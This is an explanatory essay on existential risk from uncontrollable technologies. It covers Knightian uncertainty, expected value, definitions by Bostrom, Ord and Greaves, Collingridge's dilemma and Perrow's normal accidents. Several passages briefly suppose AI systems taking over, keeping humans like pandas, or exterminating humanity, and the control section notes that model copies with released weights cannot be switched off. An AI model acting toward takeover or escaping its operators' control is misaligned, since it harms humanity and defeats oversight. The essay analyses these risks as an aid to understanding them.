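# Uncontrollable technology as a gamble with humanity's future

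## Where the worry comes from and the concepts it uses

Several philosophers and scientists hold that humanity should not deploy a technology it cannot control if that technology might destroy humanity's whole future, and they liken deploying it to a bet. The idea developed in the 1940s and 1950s in response to nuclear weapons, and later writers applied it to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent machines. It draws on ethics and on decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain.

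The argument concerns a new technology that is beyond control, meaning that once it is in use, nobody can steer it, stop it or take it back. Its worst possible outcome is an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Nobody can say with good reason how likely that outcome is, so deploying the technology is a blind gamble with humanity's future. The argument concludes that no one should take this gamble, because the stake is so large.

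### A short history

Some of the people building the atomic bomb were among the first to reason along these lines about a real technology. In June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent a secret paper to the government. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) granted that science had often supplied a defence against the weapons it created, but warned that it could promise none against this one, so protection would have to come from politics. They foresaw an arms race and judged its timing rather well, expecting other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. They feared the ruin of nations but did not yet consider the end of the species.

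The British philosopher Bertrand Russell began his first known comment on the bomb three days after Hiroshima and heard about Nagasaki while writing it. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) wrote that mankind would either perish or acquire some slight degree of common sense. Yet he pictured survivors of the next war living in small farming communities, as people did in the Dark Ages.

The hydrogen bomb deepened the worry. In December 1954 Russell gave a BBC talk, "Man's Peril". According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he drew on the testimony of scientists and strategists and looked to an authoritative statement of scientific opinion as a first step. That statement came the following July, when Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* warned that a war with hydrogen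 bombs might quite possibly end the human race, since nobody knew how far the radioactive dust would spread. The experts the signatories had consulted would not call the worst outcome certain, but they could not rule it out. The manifesto is the first text in this history to combine both parts of the later argument, that everyone's survival is at stake and that nobody can give the odds.

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) widened the question from weapons to technology in general. He argued that humans' power to act had outgrown their ability to foresee the results, and that ignorance of the final consequences was itself a reason for restraint.

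Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that the next dangerous inventions might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but one engineered organism or tiny robot can become many. He also feared that small groups could make such things with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse, each side waiting to tell the other "I told you so". This history is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of either kind, but it is a weaker objection to someone who claims only that the worst is possible.

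In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk and classified the ways an existential catastrophe might happen. The astronomer Martin Rees considered the combined dangers in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* and gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked whether continued invention will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing or global governance changes greatly. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

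### Odds, known and unknown

Rees's even odds raise an obvious difficulty. What could such a number mean, when there is one civilization and one century?

The word "probability" can mean a frequency or a degree of belief. A fair die lands on six in about one throw out of six, a frequency anyone can check by throwing it many times. A bride who puts the chance of rain on her wedding day at 30% is reporting how confident she is. We can measure her confidence by asking how much she would pay for a ticket worth £1 if it rains. If she would pay at most 30p, her degree of belief is 30%. Forecasts of human extinction are also degrees of belief. They may be well or badly reasoned, but they cannot be based on how often humanity has gone extinct before. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance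 of surviving.

Much of the later debate relies on a related distinction that the American economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. The odds for a perfect die can be calculated without throwing it. The chance of a house fire can't be calculated this way, but an insurer can count how many houses burned in earlier years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can't calculate the odds either, and there are too few similar cases to count. He has only an estimate, and a second estimate of how far to trust the first.

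Knight kept the word "risk" for the die and the fires, and called the manufacturer's position "uncertainty". The practical difference lies in whether one can pool cases. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but since the share that bursts is nearly constant, the producer treats the loss as an ordinary cost and passes it on to the customer. Nobody can do that with a case that has no fellows. (The phrase "existential risk" does not follow Knight's rule. There, as in everyday speech, "risk" covers dangers with known odds and dangers without them.)

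People can estimate a probability even under uncertainty. Knight imagines two men in front of an urn. The first knows only that it contains red and black balls, and the second knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If forced to bet, the first will treat red and black as equally likely, while the second will give red a 75% chance. Both estimates take the same form, but the first man would abandon his 50% as soon as he glimpsed the urn's contents, and a sensible person would stake less on it.

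Knight qualified his distinction in two ways. First, he thought it a matter of degree, since a judgement probably never lacks any basis of comparison. If he is right, "nobody knows the odds" will usually mean that people know them very roughly, and what matters then is how roughly. Second, he held that when a person faces a single case in isolation, whether the odds are measurable makes no difference to what he does, because he will act on his best estimate either way. Knight thought such isolation rare, except when a decision stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Humanity's future looks like a stake of that sort. An insurer can set one burnt house against thousands still standing, but there is no second humanity to set against the loss of this one. Knight's work therefore supports the claim that the risk in a blind gamble with everything cannot be pooled like the risk of burst bottles.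 It does not establish that unknown odds are worse than known ones in a bet made once, and that claim needs a further argument.

### Expected value

The standard tool for comparing bets is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a stallholder pays £12 when a die lands on six and nothing otherwise. The expected value of one throw is one sixth of £12, or £2, so a ticket is a good buy at £1 and a bad one at £3. Someone who plays six hundred times will win close to £2 per throw on average, but someone who plays once will win either £12 or nothing.

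The values can be numbers of lives as well as sums of money. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, physicists had to consider whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Joy repeats a figure of three in a million for the chance of destroying the world, and adds that Edward Teller, whose calculation had raised the alarm, says he was later able to dismiss the danger entirely. If that figure was correct, multiplying it by the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive gives an expected number of deaths of about 7,000, not counting the later generations who would never have been born.

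The same arithmetic explains why unknown odds are such a nuisance. Let a technology bring a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *C* if catastrophe strikes, and let *p* be the probability of catastrophe. Then

expected value = (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *C*

and the bet has a positive expected value only if *p* is smaller than *B* / (*B* + *C*). Say the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the benefit is good. The limit is then 1 in 1,001. With *p* at one in a hundred, the expected value is a loss about nine times the size of the benefit. With *p* at one in a million, it is very nearly the whole benefit. A person who cannot tell which of these is closer to the truth cannot tell whether the bet is excellent or terrible, and making *C* larger only makes things harder, because the answer then turns on differences between ever smaller probabilities. Some philosophers conclude that one should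 refuse the bet, others that expected value is the wrong tool for it. The formula by itself favours neither.

### Irreversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore what it changed. Cutting hair is reversible, but felling a four-hundred-year-old oak is not, since nobody alive today will see another grow as old. People ought to know more before they take an irreversible action. After a reversible mistake, they can inspect the damage and do better next time, so trial and error is reasonable even if they know little at the start. It doesn't work when the first mistake leaves no chance to try again.

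In debates about technology, "irreversible" can mean several different things. Knowledge is hard to reverse. Bostrom writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", and Joy observes that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and can be copied freely. But this is also true of useful inventions such as penicillin, and people can stop using what they still know how to make. Joy's own example is the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Releasing something that reproduces can also be hard to reverse, because its makers may be unable to call it back. Jonas described a slower process, in which the effects of many acts accumulate until later generations face conditions that the first actors never met and for which past experience is no guide. Extinction is the extreme case, since it leaves nobody to attempt a repair.

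### Three claims under one warning

Warnings about blind gambles tend to conflate three claims: that the gamble is wrong, that it is irrational, and that the world is drifting into it without anyone having chosen it. A gamble can be wrong without being irrational. A trustee who bets his ward's inheritance on a horse at generous odds may have made a shrewd bet, but he has still wronged the ward. A gamble can also be irrational without clearly wronging anyone, as when a climber with no dependants trusts an untested rope to save ten minutes.

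The claim about sliding differs from the earlier ones because it describes how the world works without judging it. Joy's wording, "no plan, no control, no brakes", is the best known. He describes a series of small advances, each sensible on its own, that add up to great power and great danger, with commercial competition pushing the series along. His historical evidence is the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany's defeat. Joy attributes this mainly to momentum. Distrust may also lead nations into an arms race that they all dread. Franck and colleagues wrote that lack of trust, and not lack of desire for agreement, could stand in the way of preventing nuclear war.

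This evidence supports a weaker claim than "nobody chose". By Joy's own account, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, argued for continuing when some of his colleagues thought the effort should perhaps stop, and President Truman decided to use the bomb. People made choices at every stage, but nobody seems to have chosen, or even been in a position to choose, the whole course from the laboratory to two opposing nuclear arsenals.

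If dangerous technologies usually arrive that way, it is harder to call the gamble wrong or irrational, because both are criticisms of somebody who chooses. A thousand engineers and investors may each have acted reasonably and broken no identifiable duty. Jonas saw this problem and addressed his new ethics to public policy instead of private conduct, though that presupposes a public body able to act on it. An outcome that nobody chose is also not necessarily bad. No one chose the Industrial Revolution as a whole, and Joy himself believes that it immeasurably improved people's lives. The three claims need to be judged separately because they raise different questions. Whether the gamble is wrong depends on what people owe to one another and to their descendants, whether it is irrational depends on how one ought to choose when no odds are available, and whether anyone is choosing at all is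 a matter for historians and political scientists.

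## What existential risk means

A blind gamble with humanity's future risks an existential catastrophe. The simplest definition of one is human extinction, which is easy to understand but leaves out some futures that seem nearly as bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a regime that takes over the Earth, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance, and rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. But most of the damage came earlier, when the regime became impossible to remove, because something was then bound to destroy humanity eventually.

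### From extinction to lost potential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Among the other categories, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable.

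"Terminal" here covers both death and damage that leaves the victims alive but unable ever to live as they hoped. For a single person, a life sentence in prison would qualify. Bostrom called a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years, endurable because humanity could eventually recover, but he added that this did not make them acceptable.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed the wording of the definition in two ways. First, it required extinction to be "premature". The universe will not support life forever, and Bostrom counts it as a success if humanity dies out after achieving much of what it could. Second, it required the lost potential to be for "desirable" development, so a future of great power but no worth would not fulfil that potential.

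He also enlarged the grid. Its scope now runs from one person to all or almost all future generations, and its severity from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing". According to Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, ageing prompted the addition of generations, because it kills people everywhere yet humanity survives. Torres thinks this change confused how many people a harm affects at one time with how long it lasts. For example, a survivable mutation that children inherit may affect one person today and a great many descendants. Torres would measure space and time separately.

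Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses for good, progress levels off, or collapse and rebuilding repeat forever. Bostrom finds the endless cycle hard to explain, because its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilization every time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur no matter what the survivors had learned.

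Flawed realization means humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and cannot feasibly fix this. Machines without consciousness might inherit a rich world with nobody to enjoy it, or a good beginning might decay as humanity splits into competing factions. Subsequent ruination means humanity loses good prospects after reaching maturity, perhaps because of hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes it for completeness, since people today can do little about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

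### From potential to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord found a case that Bostrom's wording does not settle, in which a tyranny takes over the world and leaves humanity a slight chance of ever escaping. It seems this should count as an existential catastrophe, because people should strive to avoid it for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They concluded that potential comes in degrees and proposed a new definition: "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

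Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100 points, and immediate extinction would reduce it to 0. A tyranny then takes over under which life has no value on balance, leaving a 1% chance that humanity escapes and regains its old prospects. Expected value falls from 100 to 1, which is a catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. If the chance of escape disappears, expected value falls to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord count as a second catastrophe. If people instead overthrow the regime, expected value rises sharply. They call this an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden good turn in a fairy tale.

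Whether the end of hope counts as a second catastrophe depends on how bad life under the regime is. If that life is worth 5 points instead of none, the future is worth about 6 points after the takeover and 5 after hope ends. That is a loss of roughly a sixth, which few people would call a large fraction.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to the language of potential, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He describes three futures with no way out: a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a world whose civilization has taken a terrible form. In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the research group Convergence Analysis quotes his explanation that destruction may be nearly complete, leaving "some remote chance of recovery". His definition therefore covers the tyranny with a slim chance of escape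 and avoids the word "permanent". Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority of" before "potential" in the definition, because "destruction" alone can sound total.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) examines several possible meanings of "potential". If potential is the value of the best future still possible, the tyranny hardly reduces it, because escape remains possible. Even extinction might not reduce it, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. If potential is instead the value humanity could expect by acting as well as possible from now on, the definition excludes cases it ought to include, since people fear a lasting tyranny precisely because they do not expect humanity to act well under it. Greaves concludes that the only satisfactory reading of "potential" is expected value, and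 that using the term "expected value" would be less confusing.

Her test can be written as a comparison. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the event in question, and *X* the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* if *C*] > *α* × (E[*V*] − E[*V* if *X*])

where E stands for expected value and *α* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% reasonable too. The left side is what the event costs, and the bracket on the right is what extinction would cost.

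One could judge an event by its actual results rather than its expected ones. Greaves considers this reasonable but notes an odd consequence. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, which slightly alters who is later born and leads, a century on, to a permanent dictatorship. Judged by its results, the help was an existential catastrophe. Calling it that does no practical harm, since refusing to help was just as likely to end badly, but most people would rather say that a harmless act happened to cause a catastrophe. People living under a new tyranny also couldn't be sure that a catastrophe had occurred until they knew how long the tyranny would last.

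### Which probabilities count

A definition in terms of expected value needs probabilities, and its supporters disagree about which kind to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given a person's evidence, whether or not that person has worked it out correctly.

Whether the first atomic test was an existential risk depends on which kind of probability we use. Before the test, there was a fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. The fear proved groundless, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule out the danger at the time, and people can only decide based on what they know. If the relevant probability is the objective chance of ignition, there was never any risk. Evidential probability is the useful notion for someone deciding whether to deploy a technology,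 because they don't know the objective chance.

Calculating the future's expected value from evidence creates another difficulty, because discovering a catastrophe can then count as a catastrophe itself. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while the public still hopes for a successful revolt. When the public learns the truth, the expected value of the future, given its evidence, falls sharply, but the catastrophe was the earlier takeover. Greaves therefore judges an event by what it would cause, not by what it would be evidence of. She takes each possible world in which the event does not happen and moves its probability to the worlds that would have resulted if it had. Discovering the secret would not make the regime permanent, so permanence remains as likely as before and the discovery does not count as a catastrophe.

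Greaves also requires that the loss be permanent, to exclude an unrealistic but awkward case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, even though the later future is unharmed. Greaves sees this requirement as a way to focus on the dangers people actually face.

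### Hard cases

The definitions agree about a permanent world tyranny, which only the extinction-based account leaves out. They part company elsewhere.

| Case | Bostrom: permanent loss of potential | Ord: potential almost wholly destroyed | Cotton-Barratt and Ord: loss of expected value | Value actually lost, judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent world tyranny | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
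| Tyranny with a slim chance of escape, later overthrown | No, if "permanent" is literal | Yes | Yes | No |
| War that kills 99%, then full recovery | No | Only if recovery was unlikely | Only if recovery was unlikely | No |
| Unfeeling machines replace humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thriving, conscious machines kill all humans | No | No, if they are moral agents | No, if their future is as good | No, if their future is as good |
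| Slow decline with no single cause | Yes | Yes, from the point of no return | Unclear | Unclear |

The war example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people lived on Earth at any time for a billion years, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, which is over a million times today's population.

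If the survivors rebuild, the war is not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even though it is the worst slaughter in history. On the expected-value definition, it depends on how likely recovery was when the bombs fell. If there was a 90% chance of full recovery, and nothing of value otherwise, the war removes 10 of the 100 points. If the chance was 5%, it removes 95 and is an existential catastrophe even though the survivors recovered. The expected-value definition is the best suited to uncertain outcomes, but it is hard to apply to a gamble with unknown odds, because anyone who cannot estimate the chance of recovery cannot tell whether the war was an existential catastrophe.

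Whether replacement by other minds counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "humanity" means. Bostrom uses the word for Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. He would see no catastrophe if people evolved or altered themselves into something better, and he thinks permanently ruling out such a change might itself be a catastrophe. Torres objects with a story in which someone copies a religious extremist's mind into a computer. The copies multiply, become far cleverer than humans, exterminate them, and then flourish across the cosmos. This is not an existential catastrophe under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and prospered. Yet Torres notes that Bostrom treats the destruction of humanity by its machines as an existential risk.

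Torres wants the definition to refer to the present population or any future population "that we care about". That gives the expected answer in both stories, but it makes the definition depend on who "we" are. Greaves accepts the less comfortable verdict, arguing that from an impartial point of view, replacement need not be a catastrophe if the newcomers share the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans matter. Even replacement by unfeeling machines might not be a catastrophe if the machines then created many other beings with good lives. The killing would still be a terrible wrong, though a measure of how much value the future holds does not capture that wrong.

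Definitions based on a single event have trouble with slow decline. If each of a long series of decisions takes 1% off the expected value of the future, none comes near the threshold, but after about seventy of them half the value is gone. Bostrom avoids the problem by referring to outcomes, and one of his 2002 categories, the "whimper", was a civilization that gradually loses everything worth having. Ord dates a slow catastrophe to the point of no return, which for climate change might come long before the worst harm. He compares a world that permanently gives up technological progress to a child whose parents decide against schooling. Nobody suffers at the time, but the loss may be enormous. Greaves also describes a version of the expected-value definition that compares the objective chances at two dates, which would include the slow decline if the dates are far enough apart.

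### Extinction risk and global catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out, and it is usually the worst part of existential risk that people have in mind. But an existential catastrophe can happen without extinction, and extinction without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a hostile artificial intelligence that takes over and creates a nearly worthless future, yet preserves humans much as humans preserve giant pandas. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear by evolving into a wiser species. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp complain that the media keep reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

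Global catastrophic risk is a broader term than existential risk. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used it loosely for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, while other writers set a figure, such as the death of 10% of the world's population. Bostrom's later threshold of civilizational devastation is also less severe than an existential catastrophe. The Black Death would count as a global catastrophe by most of these standards, though humanity recovered from it.

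Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can draw the line in practice. Economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead, so they doubt anyone could know whether a given disaster would permanently alter the course of humanity. They would ask how much an event raises the overall likelihood of extinction, including by weakening societies before the next disaster. This is a strong objection to sorting real dangers into two categories and ignoring one. But the distinction still holds, since a plague may clearly differ from the end of humanity even if no one can tell beforehand which plague will lead to it.

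Others object to the ranking that the distinction implies. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's grid for leaving genocide outside existential risk because it destroys a people and not all of humanity. Bostrom would presumably reply that the grid sorts harms by their reach and does not imply that the smaller ones are tolerable. That would be a fair defence of the definition, but he also argues that reducing existential risk should usually take priority when people act out of impersonal concern for humankind.

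### Whose idea of a good future?

The most persistent criticism is that the word "potential" presupposes a contested ideal. Transhumanists, who hope technology will take people beyond their present biological limits, think fulfilling humanity's potential means increasing knowledge, power and productivity. An anarcho-primitivist might say it means returning to hunting and gathering. Torres holds that no fact about the world could settle the dispute.

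Cremer and Kemp criticize Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation. Under his scheme, a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without major technical progress counts as an existential catastrophe, as nuclear extinction does. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people outside a small circle of transhumanists and utilitarians would agree. They think vaguer definitions may be worse, because a researcher's values still shape them but are harder to see.

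Bostrom grants that the concept is partly evaluative and compares it to "democracy". Everyone can see that a black hole is not a democracy, but some real governments are impossible to classify without taking a political stand. Similarly, he says, almost anyone would see failure in a future where a few miserable people scrape by in a wrecked ecosystem and great technologies lie unused. He adds that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria. This does not fully answer the objection, because the contested judgement is the decision to count stagnation as an existential catastrophe. His better reply is that people do not yet know what the best future would be, so they should keep their options open, since a civilization that can still learn and change course can correct its mistakes about value.

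Ord similarly proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp argue that this is circular, because judging whether humanity is safe requires knowing which futures count as disasters, which in turn requires some view of humanity's potential. They concede that almost everybody would want to avoid certain outcomes, including extinction. The circularity is therefore least serious for extinction and most serious for stagnation and disputed utopias. Cremer and Kemp suggest studying the probability of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which societies are worth having.

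A related complaint is that talk of "humanity's" potential ignores every other creature. In *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's answer that he does not think only humans count. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and he would include any new moral agents that humans gave rise to. Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, argue that a definition about Earth-originating intelligence gives too little weight to the humans who exist, whom researchers can ask what future they want.

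Judging even extinction to be a loss requires a theory of value. Greaves notes that its badness follows naturally if one adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Its badness is less clear on views that count only effects on particular people, and it may not be bad at all on views that give very strong priority to preventing suffering. Some writers think early extinction would be an improvement, because of what humans do to other species. If extinction would lose no value, the right side of Greaves's formula is zero, and a stubbed toe that lowers the value of the future by any amount becomes an existential catastrophe. She accepts that people who hold such views would need a different benchmark. Bostrom's definition, by contrast, counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that turned out to be relatively benign.

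A theory of value also has to deal with losses that fall below the threshold. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares a 1% danger of extinction with a change that would make every future century 5% worse. Only the first is an existential risk, yet the second loses about five times as much expected value. Bostrom anticipated this problem, writing that the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they are spread evenly in between. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a commenter defended a modest version of the all-or-nothing picture, in which most lasting changes that lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of those futures' value. If so, few important losses fall below the threshold, but that is a guess about how history will go and doesn't follow from any definition.

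## What it means for a technology to be beyond control

A technology is a blind gamble only if it is beyond control and could cause a catastrophe. People use "beyond control" to describe four different failures, and a technology can have one without the others.

- **Steering:** nobody can direct the technology's effects. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day has started a fire he can't steer.
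- **Stopping:** nobody can halt it while it operates. A lorry whose brakes fail on a hill still answers to the wheel, but the driver can't stop it.
- **Reversal:** nobody can undo what it has done. A surgeon who amputates a leg steers every cut and could put down the saw at any moment, but cannot put the leg back.
- **Spread:** nobody can keep it from other people. Each owner of a musket controlled his own weapon, but no king could keep gunpowder to himself.

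It also matters who has control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so whether a technology is under control depends on whose goals one considers and at what level. In a nuclear crisis, a president may have perfect control of the missiles while the people living near the targets have no control over anything that matters to them.

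### Four technologies compared

| Technology | Can people steer its effects? | Can they stop it? | Can they reverse the consequences? | Can they prevent its spread to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The blast, yes; the fallout, no | Only before launch | Not the deaths; the land recovers slowly | Partly |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Not after release | Production, yes; gas already in the air, no | The ozone layer, over decades | Largely, by treaty |
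| Self-spreading gene drive | Mainly by design, before release | Perhaps, with a second release | Doubtful | Only with difficulty |
| Autonomous AI system | Imperfectly | Usually, if its operators control the computers | Depends on what it has done | Not once the model is public |

Nuclear weapons are under tight control until someone fires them. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile once it is launched, and the wind determines where the fallout lands. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Nine states have them today. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it.

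Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans, have almost the opposite profile. They drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there no matter who released them, and some last about a century. Nobody could direct or collect the gas once it was released. Yet governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People can control a technology even when they cannot control its effects, if they can shut off the source and the damage already done is bearable.

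A gene drive comes closest to being beyond control in all four senses. It is a genetic element that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half or so, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. If a fraction *p* of the gene copies in a population carry a drive that passes to all offspring and does no harm, the fraction in the next generation is 2*p* − *p*², which is almost double when *p* is small. Starting from one copy in a thousand, the drive would be in more than half of the copies within ten generations, which is a year or less for many mosquitoes. Biologists have proposed drives that die out by themselves, and second drives that would overwrite the first, though nobody could recall a second drive either. A technology that is beyond control is an existential risk only if its worst effects are also large enough,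 and a drive aimed at one species of mosquito is unlikely to threaten humanity.

Control over an AI system depends heavily on where it runs. A company can usually switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't switch off copies once strangers have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

### Easy to change, then hard to change

People can also lose control of a technology over decades. To avoid a harm, they must know that the technology causes it and be able to change the technology. David Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time.

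When a technology is young, few people depend on it and its makers can alter it cheaply. But its social effects have not happened yet, and Collingridge thought nobody could predict them. By the time wider use makes the effects visible, other industries have built on the technology, workers have trained for it and customers have arranged their lives around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, stresses that these groups now have an interest in keeping the technology as it is, so they resist control just when its critics know what to ask for. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge's name for this predicament, the "dilemma of control".

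Chlorofluorocarbons fit the pattern well. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire. By the time scientists warned in 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world relied on them. But the dilemma Collingridge described is a strong tendency rather than a law. Governments did act thirteen years after the warning, helped by the prospect of substitutes. People also sometimes foresee dangers early, as Franck and colleagues did when they predicted a nuclear arms race before anyone had exploded a bomb.

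His remedy was to make mistakes easier to correct rather than to forecast better. People should prefer options whose errors come to light quickly and cost little to fix. The encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* describes this as "Intelligent Trial and Error": many people share the power to decide, changes come in manageable steps, and designs stay flexible. For example, a town that doesn't know how much electricity it will need might build small power stations one at a time and stop at three if demand is lower than expected. If it commits to one giant station instead, it finds out ten years later whether it guessed right. The small stations may cost more per unit of power, but they let the town change course.

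Collingridge's advice is good for most technologies, but like all trial and error it fails if the first serious mistake is an existential catastrophe. For technologies that carry this risk, the advice is useful only for choosing between designs. Other things being equal, a design that can be recalled is preferable, such as a gene drive that dies out rather than one that persists.

### Accidents in complex systems

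Collingridge wrote about societies that can't change a technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow asked why trained operators lose control of a single plant even with all the controls in front of them. He blamed the combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that operators have no time to think. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling error can wait a few days, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

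Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. A relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Their instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The plant could have coped with any one of these small faults. Chin and colleagues say control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Here the operators could intervene, but false readings led them to do the wrong thing.

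Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen often. He doubted that more safety equipment would prevent them, since each new device adds parts that can interact. Safety equipment can also encourage people to take more risk. For example, ships' captains went faster in fog when they had radar. He concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but he was willing to accept chemical plants and air travel and try to improve them.

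Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and tightly coupled, and found very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and a habit of reporting errors. Their findings suggest that accidents in such systems need not be frequent. But Perrow claimed only that accidents will happen sooner or later, so his theory is compatible with a long safe record and hard to refute. It also gives little guidance on how soon to expect an accident. That matters because a plant that runs for forty years would probably have an accident at a rate of one in fifty years, but almost certainly not at a rate of one in fifty thousand.

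### Does technology have its own momentum?

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner applied the worry about control to whole societies. He argued that technology develops by a momentum that nobody directs, though he did not think that machines have a will. A technology needs supporting conditions, so a society that has accepted cars must supply roads, fuel, traffic laws and drivers. People also change their aims to suit the means they already have, so that an agency with rockets finds reasons to launch them. Winner called this "reverse adaptation". As many such adjustments accumulate, societies drift towards conditions that nobody intended.

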